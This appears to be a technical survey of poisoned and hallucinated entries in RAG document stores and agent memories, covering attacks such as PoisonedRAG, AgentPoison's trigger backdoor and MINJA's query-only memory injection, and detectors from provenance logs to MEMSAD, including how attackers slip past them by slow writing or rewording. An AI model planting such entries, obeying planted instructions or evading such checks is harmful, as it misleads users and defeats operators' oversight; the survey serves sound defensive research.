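# Detecting poisoned and hallucinated entries in the knowledge stores of language models

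## How false entries get into a store that language models read and write

A language model learns from text during training, and its knowledge then stays fixed until someone trains it again. To give it newer or more specific information, developers let it search a separate collection of texts, called a knowledge store, and answer from the results. Each stored unit, such as a document, a passage, or a note about a user, is an entry. Examples of knowledge stores include a company's document database and the long-term memory of an AI agent, a system in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser.

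Some false entries are poisoned, meaning that somebody planted them to change what the model later says or does. Others are hallucinated, meaning that a model wrote them during normal operation but their source does not support them. Either kind can shape many later answers, because the store keeps the entry and the search can retrieve it repeatedly. Researchers look for such entries in records of who wrote what, in statistics on numerical representations of the text, in how a language model reacts to the text, and in contradictions with other texts. How well these methods can work depends on how the entry got in and what it has to do once it is there.

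### From a question to an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers a question by fetching related entries and giving them to the model with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under that name. The method has four steps.

1. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns every entry into an embedding: a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When a question arrives, the system embeds that too.
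2. The system compares the question's embedding with those of the entries.
3. It fetches the k entries with the highest scores, the "top k". Lewis and colleagues trained with k set to 5 or 10.
4. It joins those entries to the question, and the language model writes an answer from the whole.

The usual score in the second step is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a question embedding *q* and an entry embedding *e* it is

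$$\cos(q,e)=\frac{q\cdot e}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i e_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. With only two numbers per text, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the arithmetic is the same. Some systems, including the original one, use only the numerator.

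None of the four steps tests whether an entry is true. The score measures how closely an entry's subject matches the question's, so a false sentence about a company's chief executive scores about as high as a true one for the question "who is the chief executive?"

### A memory that the model writes itself

The store in the original experiments was a snapshot of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million pieces of 100 words, and nothing entered it while the system ran. An agent's memory, by contrast, grows with use, and the model itself often writes it. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts candidate facts from a conversation, looks up similar entries, and has the language model choose one of four operations: add the fact, update an existing entry, delete an entry that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing. A false candidate can therefore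 lead the model to delete a true entry that a later check would have needed as evidence.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways entries get into an agent's memory. An explicit instruction can tell the agent to remember something, which it stores as given. The developer's standing instructions can ask the model to save whatever seems relevant. When a session ends, or the conversation outgrows the amount of text the model can process at once, the model stores a summary of the history. After finishing a task, it may also write up what it did as a reusable procedure. In all but the first case, the model decides what to store. It bases that decision on a single stream of text that mixes the user's words, web pages and tool results, and Dash and colleagues argue that models cannot reliably tell which part came from where.

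*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its attack on document stores with a store drawn from Wikipedia. The store contains a passage that names Sam Altman as chief executive of OpenAI, and an attacker adds one that names Tim Cook. When a user asks who runs OpenAI, the search and the model both work as designed. The search gives the planted passage a high score because it addresses exactly that question, the system places the passage in front of the model, and the model answers "Tim Cook".

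False entries can do damage for longer in agents. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but one with memory may store the claim as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

A planted instruction can fail to be stored, retrieved or acted on. Yang and colleagues planted one instruction in a tool result and followed it through five memory systems. The systems stored some version of it in 61 to 99 percent of runs and retrieved it in 33 to 90 percent of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 8 to 21 percent. In one banking run, the memory system held the planted text word for word, but its search returned only extracted facts that did not include that text. An agent that retrieves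 a poisoned entry and acts on it then writes the new session to memory, which adds poisoned copies that the attacker did not plant. The researchers found such copies in all five systems, so removing the first entry may not remove its effect.

### Planted entries and honest errors

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for a poisoned entry to work. The search must return it for the targeted question, and the model must give the attacker's answer when it is given the entry. They tested these conditions separately and together on Natural Questions, a public set of questions that people typed into Google. Texts that matched the question but asserted nothing false reached the model almost every time, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 3 percent of the questions. Texts that asserted the false answer, with no extra effort to match the question, were retrieved far less often but still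 produced the attacker's answer to 69 percent. Texts that met both conditions produced it for 97 percent.

An attacker's aim can leave signs for a detector to look for. An entry shaped for a particular question may lie unusually close to that question. Several entries that push one answer may resemble one another more than honest texts do, and wording meant to steer a model may cause an unusual reaction in it. The 69 percent figure is a reason for caution, though, because a plainly written false passage on the right subject needs little special shaping and so may show few of these signs.

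A hallucinated entry is an accidental error and has no target question. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a summariser authorised to write to the store can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. For example, a user who mentions that she might move to Lisbon may be recorded as a resident of Lisbon. *MemReader* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces polluted memories to noisy dialogue, missing references and statements whose meaning depends on earlier turns of the conversation. Such an entry comes from a trusted writer, sits among ordinary neighbours in embedding space and reads like them, so it carries no signs of an attack for a check to detect.检测 it requires comparing the entry with its source or with other entries on the same matter. An attacker who knows the detector can reshape an entry until it passes,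 but accidental errors at least do not adapt.

Poisoned entries are not always easy to tell from hallucinated ones. Some attackers get the model to write the false entry for them, and the record then lists the model as the author.

### Routes into the store

The most direct route is write access, either to the store or to the texts that feed it. Zou and colleagues say attackers could reach stores that draw on the internet through malicious Wikipedia edits, fake news or purpose-built websites, and a company's private store through insiders. They cite an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents. Their own attack required far less tampering. They chose 100 questions and planted five texts for each in the Natural Questions store, which held 2,681,468 clean texts. The system fetched five entries per question. It gave the attacker's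 answer to 97 percent of the questions with Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, and to 88 to 97 percent with seven other models. The attacker in this setting could neither inspect nor query the search component.

Five planted texts in a store of 2.68 million is about one in 536,000. The store's size gives so little protection because only the entries nearest to the question are retrieved, and the planted texts made up about 96 percent of those.

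The attack's success depends more on what else the store contains on the subject. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions and measured a success rate of 62 percent, which fell to 11 percent when they added more texts with the correct answer. They scored answers differently from Zou and colleagues, but a human check by Zou's team agreed closely with its automatic scoring, so scoring alone probably does not explain the gap between Zou's 97 percent and Zhang's 62 percent. Later attacks need fewer planted texts and are harder to dilute with correct ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question. Zhang and colleagues tested one attack from that paper in the enlarged store, where PoisonedRAG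 had succeeded 11 percent of the time, and measured 50 percent.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, attacked the memories and knowledge bases of agents in the same way, testing agents for driving, answering questions and handling health records. The attacker can write to part of the store and plants entries that the search returns when a request contains a trigger phrase. Poisoning fewer than 0.1 percent of the entries was enough, and performance on requests without the trigger fell by less than 1 percent. The abstract reports an average success rate above 80 percent, while the body reports 82 percent for retrieval and 63 percent for the attack from end to end. The end-to-end figure is the one to compare with other attacks.

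An attacker can plant false entries through ordinary conversation, without write access to the store. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker only sends queries, as any user would. The queries lead the agent to generate and record false reasoning, which it later retrieves as examples to follow when another user makes a request. In a medical example, an agent that should look up one patient's prescription looks up another's. On average, the attack got 98.2 percent of the malicious records into memory and succeeded 76.8 percent of the time. It assumes that several users share one memory. If each user had a separate store, the attacker would first have to pose as the victim, for instance by hijacking an account.

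In the remaining route, the attacker plants content in the web pages, documents, emails or tool results that the agent reads while it works, and never talks to the agent directly. According to Dash and colleagues, the attacker must get the agent to write to memory, control what it writes, and have a later session retrieve it. They cite real-world incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock.

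### Counting what a check finds and misses

Suppose a store holds 10,000 entries, 100 of them poisoned or hallucinated, and a check flags 278 entries. Attackers had targeted 50 questions, and after the flagged entries are removed, the model still gives the attackers' answer to 12 of them. These invented counts are enough to define the rates that matter.

| Rate | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
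| Detection rate | Bad entries that the check flags, out of all bad entries | 80 of 100 = 80% |
| Miss rate | Bad entries that the check lets through, out of all bad entries | 20 of 100 = 20% |
| False positive rate | Good entries that the check wrongly flags, out of all good entries | 198 of 9,900 = 2% |
| Precision of the flags | Bad entries among the flagged ones | 80 of 278 = 29% |
| Attack success rate | Targeted questions or tasks on which the attacker gets the intended result | 12 of 50 = 24% |

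Neither the miss rate nor the attack success rate can be calculated from the other, because the miss rate counts entries and the attack success rate counts questions. The 20 missed entries might all concern four questions or be spread over 20. If one remaining planted text is enough to change an answer, a check that removes four of every five planted texts may protect hardly any answers.

Papers define an attack's success rate differently. Zou and colleagues count the targeted questions that receive the attacker's answer, as in the table. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the intended content has reached the store. Yang and colleagues measure success in the session where the agent first encounters the planted text, and use a separate measure for later tasks. Success rates from different papers may therefore describe different stages of the same attack.

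### Where a check can act

A check can run before storage, over the whole store, or at retrieval, and the evidence is different in each place.

The natural time to catch a hallucinated entry is just before the system stores it, while the source conversation, web page or tool result and the writer's identity are still available. The original text may be gone a week later. However, a check at this stage cannot take into account which question the entry will later help to answer. Dash and colleagues find that agents typically store a model's entries without validating them first.

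An audit of the whole store can compare every entry with every other. This can reveal groups of suspiciously similar texts that checks on individual writes would miss, and it also covers entries added before those checks existed. However, the audit may have to process millions of entries, often without their sources, and a false entry can affect answers until the next audit.

A check at read time, when the system retrieves entries for an answer, can use the question, has only k entries to examine, and can test whether they contradict each other. But it delays every answer, and it depends on the search returning some genuine text. In the main PoisonedRAG experiment, nearly all of the five retrieved entries were planted, so there was often no genuine entry to contradict them.

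## Checking who wrote an entry, when and how often

When a system stores an entry, it can also log which account or program wrote the text, through which channel it arrived, and when. Checking this log takes little compute and does not require judging whether the text is true. The check can catch a false entry that reads exactly like a true one, provided the writer behaved unusually, but it will miss a false entry that an ordinary writer adds at an ordinary pace.

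### What the log can show

| Feature | Pattern that may point to planted entries | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A writer with no earlier entries on the subject | An employee changed teams |
| Channel | A "user preference" that came from a web page | The user asked the agent to save the page |
| Account age | Many writes from an account opened yesterday | A new customer |
| Writes per hour | Far more than this writer's usual number | A bulk import of documents |
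| Overwrites | Changes to entries that had stood for months | A correction of outdated facts |
| Repeated text | A burst of near-identical entries | A template, or a program that retried a failed write |

For the last feature, the log can store each text's fingerprint, a short code that changes little when a few words change. Fingerprints miss paraphrases, so finding those requires comparing embeddings.

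Each pattern has a harmless explanation, so a detector first needs a baseline of what is usual for the writer or the store.

### Setting an alarm on write counts

Suppose a company runs 100 agents that write to a shared memory, and each works 160 hours a month and writes 4 entries an hour on average. If the writes arrive independently and at a steady rate, the number in one hour follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly *k* writes is

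$$P(X=k)=\frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!},\qquad \lambda=4$$

The standard deviation of this distribution is the square root of its mean, here 2. A common rule puts the threshold three standard deviations above the mean:

$$T=\lambda+3\sqrt{\lambda}=4+3\times 2=10$$

The alarm goes off when an agent writes more than 10 entries in an hour. Honest agents do so in about 0.28 percent of their hours. The 100 agents work 16,000 hours a month in total, so the company would get about 45 false alarms a month. Raising the threshold to 13 entries would reduce that to about one.

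Zou and colleagues planted 500 texts in all. An account that wrote that many in an hour would set off either alarm. Spread over a month of working hours, they come to about three an hour, which is below the average for an honest agent. An attacker with a single target question needs only five texts and could write them all within an hour without standing out, since an honest agent writes five or more entries in 37 percent of its hours.

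Real write counts are less regular than the Poisson model assumes. An agent that summarises each session when it ends may write nothing for an hour and then twenty entries at once. If the standard deviation were 4, the same rule would put the threshold at 16, and an attacker could write more entries without exceeding it. The company could instead set the threshold from past data, for example at the count that only one in a thousand hours exceeded. With either method, if an attacker was already active while the company collected the data, the attacker's entries are counted as normal.

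### Wikipedia's experience with vandalism

Wikipedia has faced a similar problem for much longer, because anyone can edit most of its pages. Bots undo some malicious edits faster than any human editor could. One of them, ClueBot NG, scores each edit with a neural network that combines the wording of the change with facts about the editor, such as the number of earlier edits and warnings. According to its operators, the bot catches about 40 percent of vandalism when its threshold limits the false positive rate to 0.1 percent. An earlier setting allowed a false positive rate of 0.25 percent and caught about 55 percent of vandalism.

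Even ClueBot NG, a mature detector, misses more than half of bad edits when its operators insist on few false alarms. A check on a knowledge store's write log would probably do worse, because ClueBot NG also analyses the text and its developers could train it on many edits that people had already labelled. Much vandalism is also crude, while someone who poisons a store wants the entry to look plausible.

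### Labels for where an entry came from

A provenance label records who wrote an entry, when, and through which channel. The write-time defences listed in *The Price of Safety* (2026) include designs that attach these labels and admit only verified entries. The software around the model has to attach the label as the text arrives, because the model cannot reliably work out the source afterwards.

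The source of an entry is harder to identify when the entry is a summary. If an agent summarizes a session in which it read a user's message, a web page and a tool result, the new entry has three sources. A cautious rule gives the summary the trust level of its least trusted source. But one web page then lowers the trust level of everything the user said in that session.

A label should also list the older entries from which the agent derived the new one. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment with agents that distil new skills from earlier ones. Removing the harmful skills restored little of the lost performance, and also removing the skills derived from them restored more, but not all of it. Without a record of which entries were derived from which, an operator can still restore a snapshot of the whole memory, but that also discards every good entry written since.

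Labels help most if some channels are much more dangerous than others. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared three channels across 1,227 test cases and ten language models, with no defence in place. The attack success rate was 60.56 percent for entries that arrived as user input, 63.82 percent for tool results and 63.85 percent for messages from other agents. The paper concludes that tool results and agent messages are the more critical channels, but the gap is only about three percentage points, and one of the ten models showed the reverse order. The channels also had different sets of cases, partly because reviewers had rejected many agent-to-agent messages as implausible. The result gives some reason to watch tool results and other agents more closely, but very little reason to trust user input.

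The same researchers tested a defence that uses only the source label. It multiplies each entry's relevance score by a fixed weight before the system picks the top three. The weights are 1.0 for the original background entries, 0.9 for session summaries, 0.7 for user input, 0.4 for tool results and 0.3 for messages from other agents.

| Kind of attack | Attack success without defence | With source weights |
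|---|---|---|
| One false entry | 45.37% | 43.70% |
| A false claim split over several entries | 51.73% | 17.04% |
| An entry that takes effect only in a certain situation | 76.72% | 71.79% |
| All cases | 62.55% | 52.42% |

The weights hardly affected single false entries. A weight changes the outcome only if enough other entries on the subject can outscore the planted one. A tool result with a relevance of 0.9 still scores 0.36 after weighting, which beats a background entry with a relevance of 0.3. A claim split across entries is easier to disrupt, because it usually needs several of its parts among the three retrieved entries, and losing one can make it fail.

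The test conditions favoured the defence, because all the background entries were clean and had full weight, while every planted entry came through a channel with a lower weight. In a real store, some false entries would also have the trusted label. One of the three memory designs in the test showed signs of this problem, because it wrote session summaries from clean and planted text together, and those summaries got a weight of 0.9.

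### Trust scores that fall with age

Some systems replace the fixed weight with a trust score that each entry receives at write time and then gradually loses. A simple version halves the score every *h* days:

$$T(t)=T_0\cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

If an entry's score starts at 1 and halves every 90 days, a system with a cut-off of 0.5 stops using the entry after 90 days. This decay limits how long a planted entry can do harm, but offers no protection during the first 90 days. The system also stops using true entries with the same starting score after 90 days. Some designs keep entries longer if the agent uses them often or has used them recently. Lin and colleagues warn that such rules can preserve planted entries while legitimate ones disappear.

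Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested trust scores with decay on an agent that answers questions about hospital patients. They sent it 101 queries meant to make it confuse one patient's records with another's. They scored each candidate entry from 0 to 1, using a language model's assessment and checks on the answer, the generated code and known attack phrases, but the score did not take into account who wrote the entry.

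With GPT-4o-mini as the model, the defence rejected all 23 candidate entries, including harmless ones, which kept out the poison but left the agent with no memory to use. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those stored were poisoned. All 82 had a perfect score of 1.0, so a cut-off of 0.5 in simulated retrieval filtered out none of them.

Each run used a different model, both to run the agent and to judge the entries, so the results are better evidence about the judge than about decay. Decay removed nothing in either run, and in the first there was nothing to remove. Giving a poisoned entry the maximum starting score makes matters worse, because the system ranks trusted entries higher when it chooses examples to follow.

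### Quarantine and stricter rules for writing

Quarantine holds a flagged entry out of use without deleting it. For writes from an untrusted channel, the procedure could run as follows.

1. The system stores the entry with its label in a separate area that the search does not cover.
2. It asks for confirmation, for example from the user whose preference the entry claims to record, or from a second source that does not depend on the first.
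3. If the confirmation comes, the system moves the entry into the store and logs who approved it.
4. If someone rejects the entry, or nobody confirms it before a deadline, it stays out. After a rejection, a reviewer also looks at other entries from the same writer and at anything the agent derived from them.

It is hard to choose which channels to hold back. Gao and colleagues included a control that refused every new write, good or bad. It cut the attack success rate to 3.70 percent, but accuracy fell to 2.20 percent in a separate test where the agent needed a legitimate new fact to answer. Quarantining new entries would have much the same effect if nobody had time to review them.

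A developer can also reduce the number of doubtful writes by narrowing the agent's write policy, the standing rules on what it may save. Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, that ran on the same language model with their default settings. Planted instructions reached the memory of Hermes, which saves information more freely, in 66.67 percent of cases, against 34.25 percent for OpenClaw. The difference was largest for false facts that contained no command, which got into Hermes's memory in 64.50 percent of cases and OpenClaw's in 8.33 percent.

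Once stored, the planted text influenced a later session in 64.70 percent of cases with Hermes and 17.40 percent with OpenClaw. Hermes loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. Multiplying the rates of storage and later influence for each kind of attack, then averaging the results, gives an end-to-end success rate of about 43 percent for Hermes and 5 percent for OpenClaw. The agents differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the write policy. It still supports a narrow write policy as a sensible first step, because planted text that is never stored does not have to be detected later.

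To catch entries that get through, Dash and colleagues propose a monitor that would compare each entry, once stored, with what the agent is permitted to save, do and contact. An entry that sends invoices to an unapproved address would raise an alarm even if a trusted account had written it at a normal pace. The monitor would need to read the entry itself, not just the write log. They did not test this idea, or the provenance tracking and quarantine that they also recommend.

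### Planted memories in deployed assistants

Companies have already tried to plant entries in the memories of commercial assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to make an assistant remember a company or its website favourably. The links were behind "Summarize with AI" or similar buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt to write a summary and remember the site as, for instance, a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, so a list of known criminals would not have helped detect them.

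Such an entry would look ordinary in the assistant's write log because it is a single write, made at a normal hour through the user's own account and input box. A system that trusts user input more than web pages would give it the higher level of trust. The assistant's provider might notice very similar sentences appearing in many users' memories within a few weeks, but this pattern would not be visible in any single user's log.

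The useful traces were outside the memory, in emails, chat messages and records of clicks. Microsoft recommends that security teams search these for links to assistants whose pre-filled text contains words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". Its report gives no false positive rate for these searches, and a harmless link that asks an assistant to cite its sources would also match. Microsoft counted attempts and does not report how many of the 50 prompts changed anyone's memory, though it says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

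### Honest relays, patient writers and missing labels

A reliable source can pass on false text in good faith, as when a colleague forwards a forged notice or a respected website carries a stranger's comment. The source can also be the attacker. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, include employees, contractors and vendors among the possible attackers on an office assistant. These people know the projects and the names involved, and their messages come from addresses with a long history of harmless use. The researchers' tests included attacks by email, and about 98 percent of the planted messages reached memory across the agents tested. In these cases, a label correctly identifies the sender but doesn't show whether the message is true.

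An attacker can avoid the alarm on write counts by adding entries slowly, as the 500 texts spread over a month showed, and can wait for a new account to age. Few direct measurements exist, so it is hard to say how often this happens in practice. Dash and colleagues, Sunil and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues all tested attacks on agent memory, but none measured an alarm based on write counts, account age or the age of overwritten entries. The source weights in *MemPoison* come closest to a test of the write log alone, and they used one of six features.

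Many stores could not support such a test today because, according to Dash and colleagues, current agent systems have no robust way to track where stored entries came from. An operator can start labelling new entries now, but the origin of the old ones remains unknown. If the operator trusts all the old entries, any poison among them stays in the store, but distrusting them all would mean quarantining most of the store.

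## Finding single outliers in embedding space

An entry's embedding carries information about its content, which the write log does not. A store built for RAG already holds an embedding for every entry, so a statistical check on them takes little extra computation. The check scores how unusual each embedding is and flags the entry if the score passes a threshold. It can work only if the embeddings of planted entries lie where those of good entries rarely do.

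### Length and distance from the centre

The simplest score is the length of the embedding, also called its norm:

$$\lVert e\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}$$

An embedding's length, which is 5 for (3, 4), is worth checking if the search ranks entries by the dot product *q·e*, because an attacker can then raise an entry's rank by making its embedding longer. Cosine similarity divides this product by both lengths, so a longer embedding has no advantage. Some systems also scale every embedding to length 1, in which case length can't distinguish one entry from another.

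Zhang and colleagues tested a length filter against 13 attacks on Natural Questions, using cosine similarity for the search. The filter did not lower any attack's success rate by more than one percentage point.

A second score measures how far an entry lies from the centre of the store. If *ē* is the average of all the embeddings, the score is

$$d(e)=1-\cos(e,\bar e)$$

Flagging the entries farthest from the centre of the embeddings should work when the store covers one subject and the planted entry is about something else. But a company's store may hold contracts, programming notes and holiday rules. The average of those resembles none of them, so many good entries are far from the centre too. A false passage about the company's chief executive is also roughly as far from the centre as a true one.

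### Mahalanobis distance

Distance from the centre treats every direction alike. Mahalanobis distance takes into account that good entries vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. In its squared form, it is

$$m(e)=(e-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(e-\mu)$$

Here μ is the mean of a set of good embeddings, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they spread in each direction. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25. An entry 2 units from the mean in the first direction scores 2²/4 = 1, which is unremarkable, but an entry 2 units away in the second direction scores 2²/0.25 = 16.

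Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, used this score to protect systems that answer medical questions. The defender first collects clean documents that belong to the questions in need of protection. These form the anchor set, which supplies μ and the sample covariance *S*. With hundreds of numbers per embedding, *S* is often impossible to invert reliably, so the researchers blend it with a simpler matrix:

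$$\Sigma_\beta=(1-\beta)\,S+\beta\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)}{d}\,I$$

The fraction tr(*S*)/*d* is the average variance over the *d* directions, and *I* is the identity matrix. A larger β makes the directions count more equally. Raising β from 0.001 to 0.2 lowered the detection rate from 99 percent to between 95 and 98 percent, so the differences between directions seem to help with detection. The system flags any document that scores higher than 95 percent of the anchors.

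Planted documents stand out because of their angle to the clean documents. With Contriever, a widely used encoder, the retrieved clean documents lay at an average angle of about 70 degrees to the question, a cosine similarity of only 0.34. A planted document lies much closer to the question, so it is at a wide angle to the clean documents, which Xian and colleagues describe as near-perpendicular. With MedCPT, an encoder trained on medical texts, the angle between questions and clean documents was only 41 to 53 degrees, yet the detector still worked. The detector therefore probably doesn't need a right angle, as long as the planted document differs from the anchors in a direction in which the anchors vary little.

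The researchers tested 225 combinations of document collection, encoder, question set and planted content. With MedCPT and a scientific encoder called SPECTER, their score caught over 98 percent of planted documents, while embedding length caught less than half. With Contriever, both caught over 95 percent. Embedding length probably worked there because Contriever gives longer texts longer embeddings, and the planted documents differed in length from the clean ones. Zhang and colleagues also used Contriever, but their length filter failed, so the success of embedding length here probably depended on the particular planted texts. The Mahalanobis score also caught more than 95 percent of PoisonedRAG's texts.

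These detection rates are high, but the threshold alone implies that the detector would flag about 5 percent of good documents. The real share is probably higher, because the same anchors are used to estimate the shape of the data and to set the threshold, and new documents will fit that shape less well than the anchors do. The defender must also know which questions to protect and have clean documents for them. Xian and colleagues report no test against an adaptive attacker, who would design documents to pass the detector.

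Mahalanobis distance did far worse on an agent's memory. In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) applied it to a store of 1,000 short synthetic entries in seven categories, including reminders, preferences and configuration settings. It flagged every planted entry, but also 96.4 percent of the good ones. Gowda attributes these false positives to the variety of the entries. A small reference set may also have contributed, since the main experiments used 50 good entries, which is too few to determine the covariance of 384-dimensional embeddings.

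### One-class classifiers

A one-class classifier learns a boundary around examples of good entries and flags whatever falls outside. It needs no examples of poisoned ones. A common version, the one-class support vector machine, computes

$$f(e)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\exp\!\left(-\gamma\lVert e-e_i\rVert^2\right)-\rho$$

and flags the entry if *f*(*e*) is negative. Each exponential is close to 1 if the new embedding is near the training example *eᵢ* and close to 0 if it is far away. Training chooses the weights αᵢ and the cut-off ρ so that most of the examples end up inside the boundary, and γ controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance.

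The boundary can consist of several separate regions, so it suits a store with contracts, programming notes and holiday rules better than a single centre does. But if the training examples include planted entries, the boundary may enclose those too. *CleanBase* (2026) reports that planted entries for one question tend to form tight clusters, which makes this more likely.

Gowda tested a simpler method based on the same idea, which scores an entry by its distance to its ten nearest good neighbours. Gowda compared methods by the probability that a random planted entry scores as more suspicious than a random good one, a measure that needs no threshold and equals 0.5 for guessing. Neighbour distance reached 0.79 for entries planted by MINJA, the attack through ordinary queries, but only 0.53 for two other attacks. A planted memory about a user's calendar is close to many good calendar entries,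 so it is not an outlier by this measure.

### Scoring an entry by its closeness to past questions

MEMSAD, Gowda's own detector, looks for unusual closeness to questions. A planted entry has to lie close to a question to be retrieved, and the defender can measure that closeness before storing the entry. MEMSAD keeps a list *H* of recent questions and compares each new entry *c* with all of them. If *E* is the encoder, the score is

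$$s(c)=\frac12\max_{q\in H}\cos\big(E(c),E(q)\big)+\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{q\in H}\cos\big(E(c),E(q)\big)$$

The first half is high for an entry aimed at one question, and the second for an entry that matches many. MEMSAD rejects the entry if

$$s(c)>\hat\mu+\kappa\hat\sigma$$

where μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of known good entries, and κ sets how strict the check is.

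Suppose five good entries score 0.22, 0.26, 0.30, 0.34 and 0.38. Their mean is 0.30 and their standard deviation 0.063, so the threshold is 0.43 for κ = 2 and 0.49 for κ = 3. Three new entries arrive, with these invented similarities to four past questions:

| New entry | Similarities | Score | κ = 2 | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted payment instruction | 0.62, 0.30, 0.20, 0.12 | 0.465 | Rejected | Stored |
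| Useful note about a dentist appointment | 0.58, 0.34, 0.22, 0.14 | 0.45 | Rejected | Stored |
| Note on a subject nobody asks about | 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.08 | 0.21 | Stored | Stored |

The first entry has a maximum of 0.62 and a mean of 0.31, which average to 0.465. Neither threshold separates it from the useful note. Gowda measured the same trade-off with InjecMEM, an attack that needs only one interaction with the agent. In a store of 200 entries, lowering κ from 2 to 1 raised the detection rate from 40 to 80 percent and the false positive rate from 0 to 10 percent.

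### The gradient coupling theorem and its limits

Gowda proves that an attacker cannot lower MEMSAD's score by gradually moving an entry's embedding without also lowering its rank in the search. Let *q\** be the past question nearest to the entry, *e* the entry's embedding, and

$$R(e)=\cos\big(e,E(q^*)\big)$$

The search ranks entries by this number when someone asks *q\**. Now suppose that the detector's score is *D*(*e*) = *g*(*R*(*e*)), where *g* is a function with a positive slope. By the chain rule,

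$$\nabla D=g'(R)\,\nabla R,\qquad g'(R)>0$$

The gradient of a function points in the direction in which the function rises fastest. The gradients of *D* and *R* point the same way, so any small shift that lowers *D* also lowers *R*. The theorem's converse is that if *D* does not always rise with *R*, an attacker can move an embedding continuously to a higher rank and a lower detection score.

For a detector that uses only the maximum similarity, the first part is true almost by definition, because *D* and *R* are the same number. For the averaged score that MEMSAD uses, it requires the extra assumption that the mean similarity does not move strongly in the opposite direction from the maximum.

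The theorem does not cover target questions missing from the history. An entry aimed at such a question can rank first for it and still score low against every question asked so far.

Even when the question is in the history, an entry may rank high without reaching the alarm threshold. Suppose the alarm depends only on the maximum score, which has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05 for good entries. With κ = 2, the threshold is 0.55. If the store covers the targeted question poorly, the best good entry may score only 0.40 on it, and a planted entry scoring 0.53 would rank first in the search without raising an alarm.

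Gowda offers a guarantee meant to cover such cases. The detector is supposed to always catch a planted entry that outscores the best good one by more than κσ̂ plus an allowance for calibration error. In the example, the lead is 0.13 and κσ̂ is 0.10, so the condition holds with an allowance of 0.02, yet the detector does not flag the entry. The proof assumes that the best good entry scores about as high as the threshold, which is not true for a poorly covered question.

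Gowda does identify one further limit, which comes from the nature of text. An embedding can in principle move by any small amount, but a text changes one word at a time, and replacing a word with a synonym may hardly move the embedding. If each of *r* replacements moves it by at most ε, both numbers change very little:

$$|R(c')-R(c)|\le r\varepsilon,\qquad |s(c')-s(c)|\le r\varepsilon$$

This kind of rewording changes an entry's rank and score only slightly. An entry just above the threshold can drop below it and keep its place in the search results, but one far above it should still be caught.

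### Results on 1,000 synthetic entries

Gowda tested MEMSAD with κ = 2 on the store of 1,000 entries. In each run, Gowda planted 5 entries from AgentPoison, an attack activated by a trigger phrase, 10 from MINJA and 15 from InjecMEM. The table compares MEMSAD's detection rates with those of three other detectors. One checks for a watermark, another measures similarity to 16 fixed questions, and the third combines several checks.

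| Attack | MEMSAD | Watermark | Fixed questions | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 40% | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| InjecMEM | 20% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| AgentPoison | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

MEMSAD flagged no good entries in this test, but it missed most of the planted ones, and its 40 percent for MINJA is four entries out of ten. In a separate simulation with 20 agents sharing a memory, MEMSAD missed four of five planted entries, and the poison reached all the agents as quickly as with no defence.

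AgentPoison's entries escaped detection because they lie close to questions that contain the trigger phrase, and the history held only ordinary questions. When Gowda calibrated the detector on questions with the trigger, it caught all of the entries. A defender would rarely have such questions in advance, since the attacker can plant an entry that is checked when written, before the trigger appears in any question.

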